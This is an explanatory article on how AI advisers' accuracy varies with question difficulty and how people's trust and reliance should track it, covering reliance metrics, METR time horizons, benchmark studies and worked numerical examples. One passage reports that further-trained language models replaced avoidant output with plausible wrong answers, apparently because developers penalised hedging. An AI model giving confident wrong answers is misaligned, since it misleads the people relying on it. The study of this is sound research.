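# AI advisers whose accuracy falls as questions get harder: effects on trust, reliance and team performance

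## What it means to match trust to an adviser's competence

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends an answer while a person or a team makes the decision. It might mark suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist, or suggest to a lender which loans to refuse. Researchers were already studying people's trust in automation in the 1980s, in settings such as industrial plants, and later extended the work to machine-learning systems and language models. Many advisers do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so the average accuracy people often use to sum up an adviser can be a poor guide to its accuracy on almost any particular question.

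Suppose an adviser answers questions that have two options. On easy questions it is right 95% of the time. On hard ones it is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. If easy and hard questions come up equally often, the adviser is right 72.5% of the time overall, and suppose that its user knows only this figure. On an easy question the user gives the advice 22.5 percentage points too little credit, and on a hard question 22.5 points too much. The user has the right figure for the adviser and the wrong figure for every question. (What the mistake costs in bad decisions depends on how well the user would have done alone.)

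### Difficulty and the accuracy curve

A question can be hard in three senses. Human difficulty is the share of people who would get it wrong, AI difficulty is how likely a given AI system is to get it wrong, and perceived difficulty is how hard it looks to the person deciding. These often go together, but not always. Multiplying two four-digit numbers looks hard and is hard for people, but a pocket calculator does it without error. Another question looks easy, but many people get it wrong: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. A child can easily recognize a dog half hidden under a blanket in a photograph, but an image classifier trained on tidy pictures of whole dogs may not.

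Of these, the user has direct access only to perceived difficulty. In the opening example, "hard" meant hard for the AI. Knowing that the AI fails on hard questions helps users only if they can recognise those questions.

An adviser's accuracy curve is its rate of correct answers at each level of difficulty. In the opening example, the curve is a single step down from 95% to 50%. The curve's shape can depend on which kind of difficulty is on the horizontal axis. Accuracy falls by definition as AI difficulty rises, since AI difficulty is the chance of a wrong answer. Whether accuracy also falls as human or perceived difficulty rises is an empirical question, and for some systems it does not.

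Average accuracy is the curve weighted by the mix of questions:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_d p(d)\,a(d)$$

where *p(d)* is the share of questions at difficulty *d* and *a(d)* is the adviser's accuracy there. So the average can move while the adviser stays the same. If four in five questions are easy, the adviser above scores 86%. If only one in five is easy, it scores 59%. A user who learned the average on one mix and then works on another has the wrong number even for the average.

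### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how well the adviser will perform. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, especially whether they adopt it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, bases this distinction on a model from social psychology. In that model, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead, as far as circumstances allow, to behaviour such as reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence can also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

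People can also rely on advice from someone they don't trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a classifier's advice. About half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Average trust was about the same with the highlighting as without it (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale). But when people had started with the wrong answer and the classifier had the right one, they switched 39% of the time with the highlighting and 30% without. That difference is borderline (p = 0.05), so it illustrates the point but doesn't prove it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From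 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and came to a similar view, that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for the two ways of going wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and its common cause is false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Imagine an alarm that catches 99% of real faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a real fault, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, and operators learn to ignore a device that looked excellent on paper. (Parasuraman and Riley also wrote of "abuse", by which they meant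 designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the effect on human performance.)

Lee and See collected cases of both failures. After the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. An adviser recommends but does not act, so the corresponding errors are adopting wrong advice (overreliance) and rejecting correct advice (underreliance).

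### Calibration, resolution and specificity

How well people avoid these errors depends partly on how well their trust matches what the automation can do. Lee and See describe this match using three properties.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. It can be shown on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

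Resolution is how finely people's trust varies with the automation's capability. It is poor when large changes in what the automation can do barely change how much people trust it.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts one mode of an autopilot more than another. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, including those caused by a change in the situation.

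When an adviser's accuracy varies with difficulty, the problem for trust is mainly one of resolution. In the opening example, accuracy ranges from 50% on hard questions to 95% on easy ones, while the user's trust stays at 72.5%. Averaged over all questions, calibration is perfect, but resolution is zero because trust doesn't change with accuracy. If accuracy fell smoothly with difficulty, the user's trust would match it only at the difficulty where accuracy was 72.5%. A user who expected the adviser to be right on 99% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones would have the opposite problem, distinguishing the two levels but overtrusting the adviser on both. Specificity also matters because difficulty can change with every question, and trust has to change as quickly.

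People seem to differ in how far their trust follows capability. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed a good deal as the automation got better or worse, while other people's hardly changed. A high general level of trust need not mean poor resolution. Lee and See report an odd result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, only as something to investigate, that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

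Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones. When all errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the adviser if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse. Trust can have resolution only when some errors are systematic, because only then does judging case by case help. Errors that are more common on hard questions are systematic in this sense, provided that the person can tell which questions are hard for the adviser.

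### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments have people answer a question alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this sequence. It lets researchers see whether the advice changed people's answers. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the advice.

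A made-up example shows the usual measures. A person working alone answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right, while the AI gets 70 right. Both are right on 45 questions and both are wrong on 15. Only the AI is right on 25, and only the person is right on the other 15. After seeing the AI's advice, the person keeps their answer wherever the two agreed. They switch to the AI's answer on 15 of the 25 questions where only the AI was right, and on 6 of the 15 where only they were right.

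| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, by all initial disagreements | 21 of 40 (52.5%) |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice adopted, by all wrong advice | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Underreliance | Right advice rejected, by all right advice | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, by cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right | 15 of 25 (60%) |
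| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, by cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong | 9 of 15 (60%) |

The switch fraction measures how much people rely on the AI, not whether they should. Overreliance and underreliance take into account whether the advice was right, but they also include cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Of the 21 pieces of wrong advice that this person "adopted", 15 were answers they had already given. To avoid this problem, Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures in the table, which exclude those cases.

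The overreliance rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the 15 cases where the person began with the right answer, the AI's advice led them to abandon it 6 times (40%). Raees and Papangelis's published formula for overreliance divides the same 6 cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. Overreliance figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

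Researchers need to report both overreliance and underreliance, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared AI systems in different roles. An AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, while an AI that simply recommended an answer did the opposite.

All these measures judge a decision by its outcome, a weakness that matters when an adviser's accuracy varies with difficulty. In the opening example, a user with no other information should always follow the advice on easy questions. That advice will be wrong 5% of the time, and the measures will count each of those cases as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that a yes-or-no measure of this kind cannot distinguish cases where the person and the AI were about equally likely to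 be right from cases where one was clearly more likely to be right.

### Why team accuracy is not enough

The simplest measure is how often the final decision was right, which 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported. This measure doesn't show whether people's errors came from following wrong advice or rejecting right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two kinds of explanation both raise the accuracy of final decisions from 50% to 60%. The adviser is right on 70 of 100 two-option questions. With one explanation, people follow it on only 30 questions, all of which it gets right, so they reject all 30 pieces of wrong advice but also 40 pieces of right advice. With the other, people follow it on 90 questions, including all 30 that it gets wrong, and the ten pieces of advice they reject are all right. Both groups make 60 right decisions, but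 the first needs to follow the adviser more often and the second needs to learn when to doubt it.

Nor does it help much to know how often people follow the advice. If people follow a 70%-accurate adviser 70% of the time, the final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. If they cannot tell good advice from bad, the expected result is

$$\text{final accuracy} = A\,p + (1-A)(1-p)$$

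where *A* is the share of advice they follow and *p* is the adviser's accuracy. With both at 70% this comes to 58%, which is worse than following the adviser every time.

### Complementarity

The usual reason for keeping a person in charge of the decision is the hope of complementarity, which Schemmer and colleagues define as the person and the AI together doing better than either does alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions be better than the AI's own, which is an easier test than the first when the person is more accurate than the AI. The person in the table ends with 69 right answers, nine more than they managed alone but one fewer than the AI, so they fall just short by either definition.

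By the formula above, people who cannot tell good advice from bad never beat the adviser on average, however often they follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that people who follow the adviser too rarely cannot beat it, however well they judge its advice. On two-option questions, a person must follow a 70%-accurate adviser more than 40% of the time to have any chance of beating it, and a 90%-accurate adviser more than 80% of the time.

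Guo and colleagues measure the loss from following an adviser too often or too rarely separately from the loss from following it on the wrong questions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but picks the best occasions. The loss from the wrong overall level of reliance is the gap between this decision-maker's performance and that of an ideal one who is free to choose how often to follow the AI. The gap between the first decision-maker's performance and the real participants' is the loss from choosing the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

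Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams achieved complementarity but gained only a small part of what was possible. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. The ideal is generous, because Guo and colleagues worked out its best choices from the same data they scored it on, but a coarser version built to avoid that problem supported the same conclusions. Discrimination loss is close to what poor resolution would produce, so the result suggests that correcting people's overall level of trust would have helped these teams little.

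Choosing when to rely on an AI adviser has little value when either the AI or the person is better on nearly every question. Guo and colleagues reanalysed another experiment, in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI outperformed them so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' own answers.

Difficulty also affects what the reliance measures describe. If the adviser from the opening example answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, it gives on average 55 wrong answers, 50 of them on hard questions, and 145 right answers, 95 of them on easy ones. An overreliance rate for the whole set therefore mostly describes what people do on hard questions, and an underreliance rate mostly describes what they do on easy ones. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often ignore task difficulty when they measure reliance.

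## How the accuracy of AI systems changes with difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and compared the accuracy of 32 language models, released between 2020 and 2023, on each group. Accuracy fell with difficulty, but the models also failed on questions that people considered very easy. However, evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that current systems succeed on much harder questions, and that at least one does as well on medical cases that most physicians get wrong as on ordinary ones.

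### Thirty-two language models on five kinds of task

The models belonged to three families: GPT from OpenAI, LLaMA from Meta, and BLOOM from the open research project BigScience. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, in many cases using people's ratings of their answers. Zhou and colleagues tested all the models on the same five kinds of task.

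| Task | What the model has to do | What makes an item harder | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | More carrying | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | More letters | 1,570 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Less well-known cities | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human assessments of difficulty | 1,544 |
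| Transformations | Reformat or edit information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Longer text and more changes to it | 730 |

To compare the tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave every item a score from 0 to 100 for the percentage of people likely to fail it. They fitted the scores to the expectations of people recruited online, so the scores are closer to perceived difficulty than to human difficulty. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50. Most of the participants were not experts, so scores on some tasks run high, such as 92 for naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto.

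Zhou and colleagues worded each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In an avoidant answer, the model refused, changed the subject or produced something that was not an answer.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and the two were strongly correlated in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. People's expectations of difficulty therefore helped predict where the models would do badly, but were much less useful for identifying where people could safely rely on them. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came closest to having a safe range in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

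Zhou and colleagues describe this problem as a lack of difficulty concordance, which is the degree to which an AI's errors fall on the questions people find hard. Concordance is perfect when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, so a sharper drop in accuracy scores higher. If accuracy follows a descending S-shaped curve, the score depends on the slope at the steepest point. If a model's accuracy instead falls evenly from 80% on the easiest questions to 60% on the hardest, the correlation between accuracy and difficulty level is perfect, but concordance is low because the model fails on a fifth of the easiest questions and still gets most of the hardest ones right. The models with further training were right more often than the raw ones, but their concordance was lower.

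The models' avoidance of questions rose only weakly with difficulty, and only on some tasks. Declining hard questions could have made the models safe to use even though they often failed on them. In the raw models, avoidance mostly consisted of output that made no sense as an answer. Further training replaced much of this output with plausible wrong answers, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues think developers' aims may explain this. Developers penalised answers that hedged, and they wanted high benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting all the easy questions right.

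Wording also affected accuracy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". The models with further training were less sensitive to wording, but at every level of difficulty it still affected whether they answered some questions correctly.

### Whether people caught the errors

In a second study with human participants, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say that they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to accept a wrong answer as correct. If people checked easy answers well and the models rarely failed on them, users would have a safe region to work in. Zhou and colleagues found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. (Anyone can see whether a proposed word uses the right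 letters.)

People could tell which questions were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them. They didn't reject more answers as difficulty rose, although the models were making more errors. The participants were marking answers, with no decision of their own at stake, and most had no special knowledge of the subject. Experts might do better, such as a chemist checking an answer about chemistry.

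### Success by length of task in 2025 and 2026

These 32 models don't show what current systems can do. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use outside tools or reason at length before answering, and leading models now do both. A model that can run a calculator should rarely fail at long addition. Models still give wrong answers instead of declining to answer, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis found in autumn 2026 that leading models differ widely in how often they do this.

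Much of the newer evidence on difficulty comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each AI agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

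$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *a(t)* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the task and not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less.

The steepness, *β*, matters to anyone who needs a success rate above 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks if *β* is 1, but only on 45-minute tasks if *β* is 0.5.

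Horizons have grown quickly. METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

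In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

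These figures fit the idea that accuracy declines with difficulty, but a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a system will succeed at it. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours, meaning that it had about an even chance of success across tasks of that length. On tasks in METR's runs that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome on most of these tasks was therefore close to certain, but could not be predicted from the task's length. Opus 4.6 was similarly uneven. According to Cotra's post, METR's set includes 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

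The curve may not be smooth either. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The result was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Within that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for the AI, so a user would have little reason to trust an agent less with a 25-minute job than with a 3-minute one.

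Errors in the human times also make success appear to fall more gently with task length than it really does, because some tasks counted as long are really short and some counted as short are really long. A rough correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both changes would make the curve steeper, though METR could not rule out that either horizon would stay the same.

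The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

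### Differences between kinds of work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and success is easy to define. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

The November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics or code, where a computer can check each attempt. This is harder for a task such as choosing a research direction, where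 nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures from real work, namely the research tasks that OpenAI's own staff gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated rates of success without human help:

| Tasks | Period | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
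| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower in the longer band than in the shorter one. The gap between monitoring and serving code was 54 points. Some of that gap may arise because monitoring jobs are shorter, but it suggests that someone deciding whether to trust an agent should consider the kind of work as well as how long it would take.

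These figures also depend on what people chose to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise since March may not be due to ability alone. Selective delegation could also make performance appear to fall less with task length than it really does. If researchers delegate a long task only when they expect it to go well, 35% overstates how well agents would do on four-to-eight-hour tasks in general. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an OpenAI report from September 2026, notes that over the previous six months people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

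AI systems seem to perform much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared two estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, one from company data and one predicted from benchmark scores. The predicted length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because this is one commentator's calculation and it extrapolates the predicted lengths from a general index of capability instead of testing agents on the companies' tasks. However, METR's finding about messy tasks points in the same direction. Users who apply a benchmark's accuracy curve to their own work will probably expect too much.

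### How quickly the curve moves

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The two scores are not directly comparable, because tools may account for part of the gain. But someone who learned in early 2025 to ignore AI answers to questions like these, and still does, would now reject correct answers about three times in four.

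AI advisers have the most room to improve on the hardest questions, so what people have learned about an adviser's limits may go out of date fastest on those questions. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Accuracy on easy questions does not always improve at the same pace, as GPT-4's results in Zhou and colleagues' study showed.

### Questions that are hard for people but not for the AI

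Some evidence suggests that AI advisers don't always get less accurate as questions get harder. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which generalist physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

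The physicians did worse on the cases meant to be harder, while the AI did about equally well on both sets, so its lead was larger on the very hard cases (47 points) than on the typical ones (33 points). This shows that a large difference in difficulty for physicians need not mean a similar difference for the AI. Physicians who discounted this system's advice because a case looked baffling would therefore be doing so when they most needed it. The two sets are different tests, with cases from different sources, so the results don't form a single accuracy curve or show that the AI improves with difficulty.

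In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how hard each exam question was for humans and for AI models. They used four sets of questions with results from real students: the United States medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They tested more than 20 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, in two ways.

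In one test, Li and colleagues showed each model a question and its correct answer, and asked how hard students would find it. They compared the models' ranking of the questions with the students' results, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.28, and was highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and lowest for the medical exam (0.13). Stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. The models tended to underestimate how much students would struggle, and they agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

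The other test was about the models' own errors. Li and colleagues hid the answers, had the models sit the exams, and worked out how hard each question was for the models as a group. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the chance that model *m* gets question *i* right depends only on the gap between the model's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

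$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

The difficulties obtained this way matched the students' results even less well than the models' estimates had. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. A model's estimates were also little better than chance at predicting which questions it would get wrong. A user who asked one of these models how hard a question is would therefore learn little about how students would do and almost nothing about whether to trust the model's answer.

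Differences in method probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the high correlations that Zhou and colleagues reported. Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions into 30 groups by difficulty and correlated difficulty with each group's average accuracy, which smooths out differences between individual questions. Li and colleagues compared single questions. The studies also covered different ranges of difficulty. Additions of 1 to 100 digits vary far more in difficulty than the questions on an exam, which are all meant for the same students. Strong models also make few mistakes on such exams, which leaves little variation in accuracy to correlate with difficulty. So difficulty for humans can predict how well an AI will do on a large batch of varied questions and still be a weak guide to whether it will answer a single question correctly.

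### Three patterns of accuracy

The evidence contains three patterns, and each has different consequences for someone deciding when to trust an adviser.

Some AI systems are right less often on questions that people find harder. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested followed this pattern on average, and so do METR's agents over the full range of task lengths. People can then use their own sense of difficulty as a warning that the AI may be wrong, and this warning is more useful when accuracy drops more sharply.

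The warning that an AI is less accurate on harder questions is false where its accuracy has no relation to how hard people find them. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux found no relation for ChatGPT 3.5, and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Microsoft's diagnostic system may be another case. If an AI is right 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and a person is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, then with nothing else to go on, the person should keep their own answer on easy questions and take the AI's on hard ones. Someone who assumed that the AI's accuracy fell on the same questions as their own might do the reverse.

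Irregular failure on easy items means that an AI gets some questions wrong that people find simple, with no obvious sign of which ones. It can occur alongside a decline in accuracy on harder questions, as it did in GPT-4. It can also depend on how people use the system. For example, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has to answer without writing out its reasoning, it scores badly on sudoku and chess puzzles that people can solve fairly quickly.

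An accuracy curve can hide irregular failures because it averages all the questions at each difficulty level. An adviser that is right on 85% of easy questions may have a 15% chance of error on each one, or it may always fail on the same 15% and never on the rest. The curve is the same in both cases, but a person could learn to recognise the questions the adviser gets wrong only in the second case, and only if those questions share a feature that people can see.

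## What one overall level of trust costs

An adviser's accuracy curve does not settle when to follow it. An adviser that is right 60% of the time is worth following where the person would be right 50% of the time, but not where the person would be right 70% of the time. The rule is to follow the adviser on a question only when its chance of being right there is higher than your own. If *a(d)* is the adviser's accuracy at difficulty *d* and *h(d)* is the person's, the person should follow the adviser where

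$$a(d) > h(d)$$

The choice matters only when the two disagree, and the rule still holds then. Let *b* be the share of questions at that difficulty that both get right. The AI alone is right on *a* − *b* of the questions and the person alone on *h* − *b*. Since *b* is the same in both, the AI is the better bet in a disagreement whenever *a* is larger than *h*, however much their errors overlap. (This assumes that the person knows nothing about the question except its difficulty.)

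Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1. The AI's accuracy falls in a straight line from 95% to 50%, and the person's falls from 80% to 60%. The lines cross where

$$0.95 - 0.45d = 0.80 - 0.20d$$

which gives *d* = 0.6, where both are right 68% of the time. The person should follow the AI on questions easier than that and keep their own answer on harder ones.

Someone with one overall level of trust treats both accuracy curves as flat, so they follow the adviser on every question or on none. On each question where that is the wrong choice, their accuracy is lower by the gap between the curves. The loss is smaller near the point where the curves cross. Following the AI at a difficulty of 0.7 lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10 points at the hardest end.

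The rule requires an estimate of the person's accuracy as well as the AI's. Ma and Lei (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, note that earlier attempts to calibrate trust had used only the AI's chance of being right. They modelled how each person made decisions, then estimated that person's chance of being right on each case from their likely performance on similar cases. In an experiment with 293 people, using both estimates led to more appropriate trust than using the AI's confidence alone.

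### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Each question has two options, and 80% of the questions are easy. The AI, from the opening example, is right on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. The person is right on 80% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and can always tell which are which. The last column shows the results for the same person and AI when only 30% of the questions are easy.

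| Policy | 80% easy, 20% hard | 30% easy, 70% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 86% | 63.5% |
| Work alone | 76% | 66% |
| Follow the AI only on easy questions | 88% | 70.5% |

On the first mix, having one overall level of trust in the AI lowers performance only slightly. Always following the AI scores ten points higher than working alone, and matching trust to difficulty adds only two more. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies have found AI advice to improve people's decisions in situations like this, where the AI is more accurate than they are. People could have got the same improvement by always following the advice, which raises the question of why they were involved.

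The trust that the person learned on the first mix lowers their accuracy on the second, even though only the mix of questions has changed. If they keep following the AI on every question, they get 63.5% right, which is 2.5 points lower than with no adviser and seven points lower than with the matched policy.

With these accuracies, always following the AI and working alone do equally well when 40% of the questions are easy. Matching trust to difficulty helps most at this mix, where it beats both by six points. This advantage shrinks to zero as the questions become all easy or all hard. To match trust to difficulty, the person doesn't need to know the mix. They only need to know whether they or the AI is better at each level of difficulty, although learning that can take many questions.

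### When people sort questions imperfectly

Users cannot always tell which questions are hard for the AI. Suppose a user spots 70% of the hard questions but mistakes 10% of the easy ones for hard. They follow the AI on questions that seem easy and answer the rest themselves. Their accuracy is then 93.5% on easy questions and 57% on hard ones, or 86.2% on the first mix, which loses nearly all of the two-point gain from perfect sorting.

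The reason is that hard questions are rare on this mix and a mistake about an easy one is expensive. Each hard question that the person spots gains them 10 points, the difference between their 60% and the AI's 50%. Each easy question that they mistake for hard loses them 15. If *H* is the share of hard questions they spot (the hit rate) and *F* is the share of easy ones they mistake for hard (the false-alarm rate), the change in accuracy compared with always following the AI is

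$$0.2 \times 0.10 \times H \;-\; 0.8 \times 0.15 \times F = 0.02H - 0.12F$$

Sorting raises the person's accuracy only if *H* is more than six times *F*. In the example it is seven times *F*, so sorting helps only slightly. If the person mistook more than one in six easy questions for hard ones, sorting would lower their accuracy even if they spotted every hard question.

The threshold depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. When 70% are hard, the same imperfect sorting gives 68.0% accuracy, two points better than working alone and 4.5 points better than always following the AI. So a person whose sense of difficulty is almost useless in one job could benefit from it in another.

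The calculation probably overstates the person's score, because it assumes that they do as well on the easy questions they mistake for hard as on other easy ones. People are likely to mistake a question for hard because they are struggling with it. If they got only 60% of those questions right, while the AI still got 95% right, each false alarm would lower the expected accuracy on that question by 35 percentage points. The hit rate would then have to be 14 times the false-alarm rate, and the person in the example would score 84.6%, less than if they always followed the AI.

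*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with the majority answers of small groups of people on 952 test questions, which ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions and the people on 49.9%. Rules that chose between the two answers according to how confident each source was raised accuracy to only 69.3%. The AI's confidence was distributed in much the same way whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in identifying the questions on which to prefer the people's answer. The possible gain was also small, since the people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

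### Weighing the evidence instead of choosing a source

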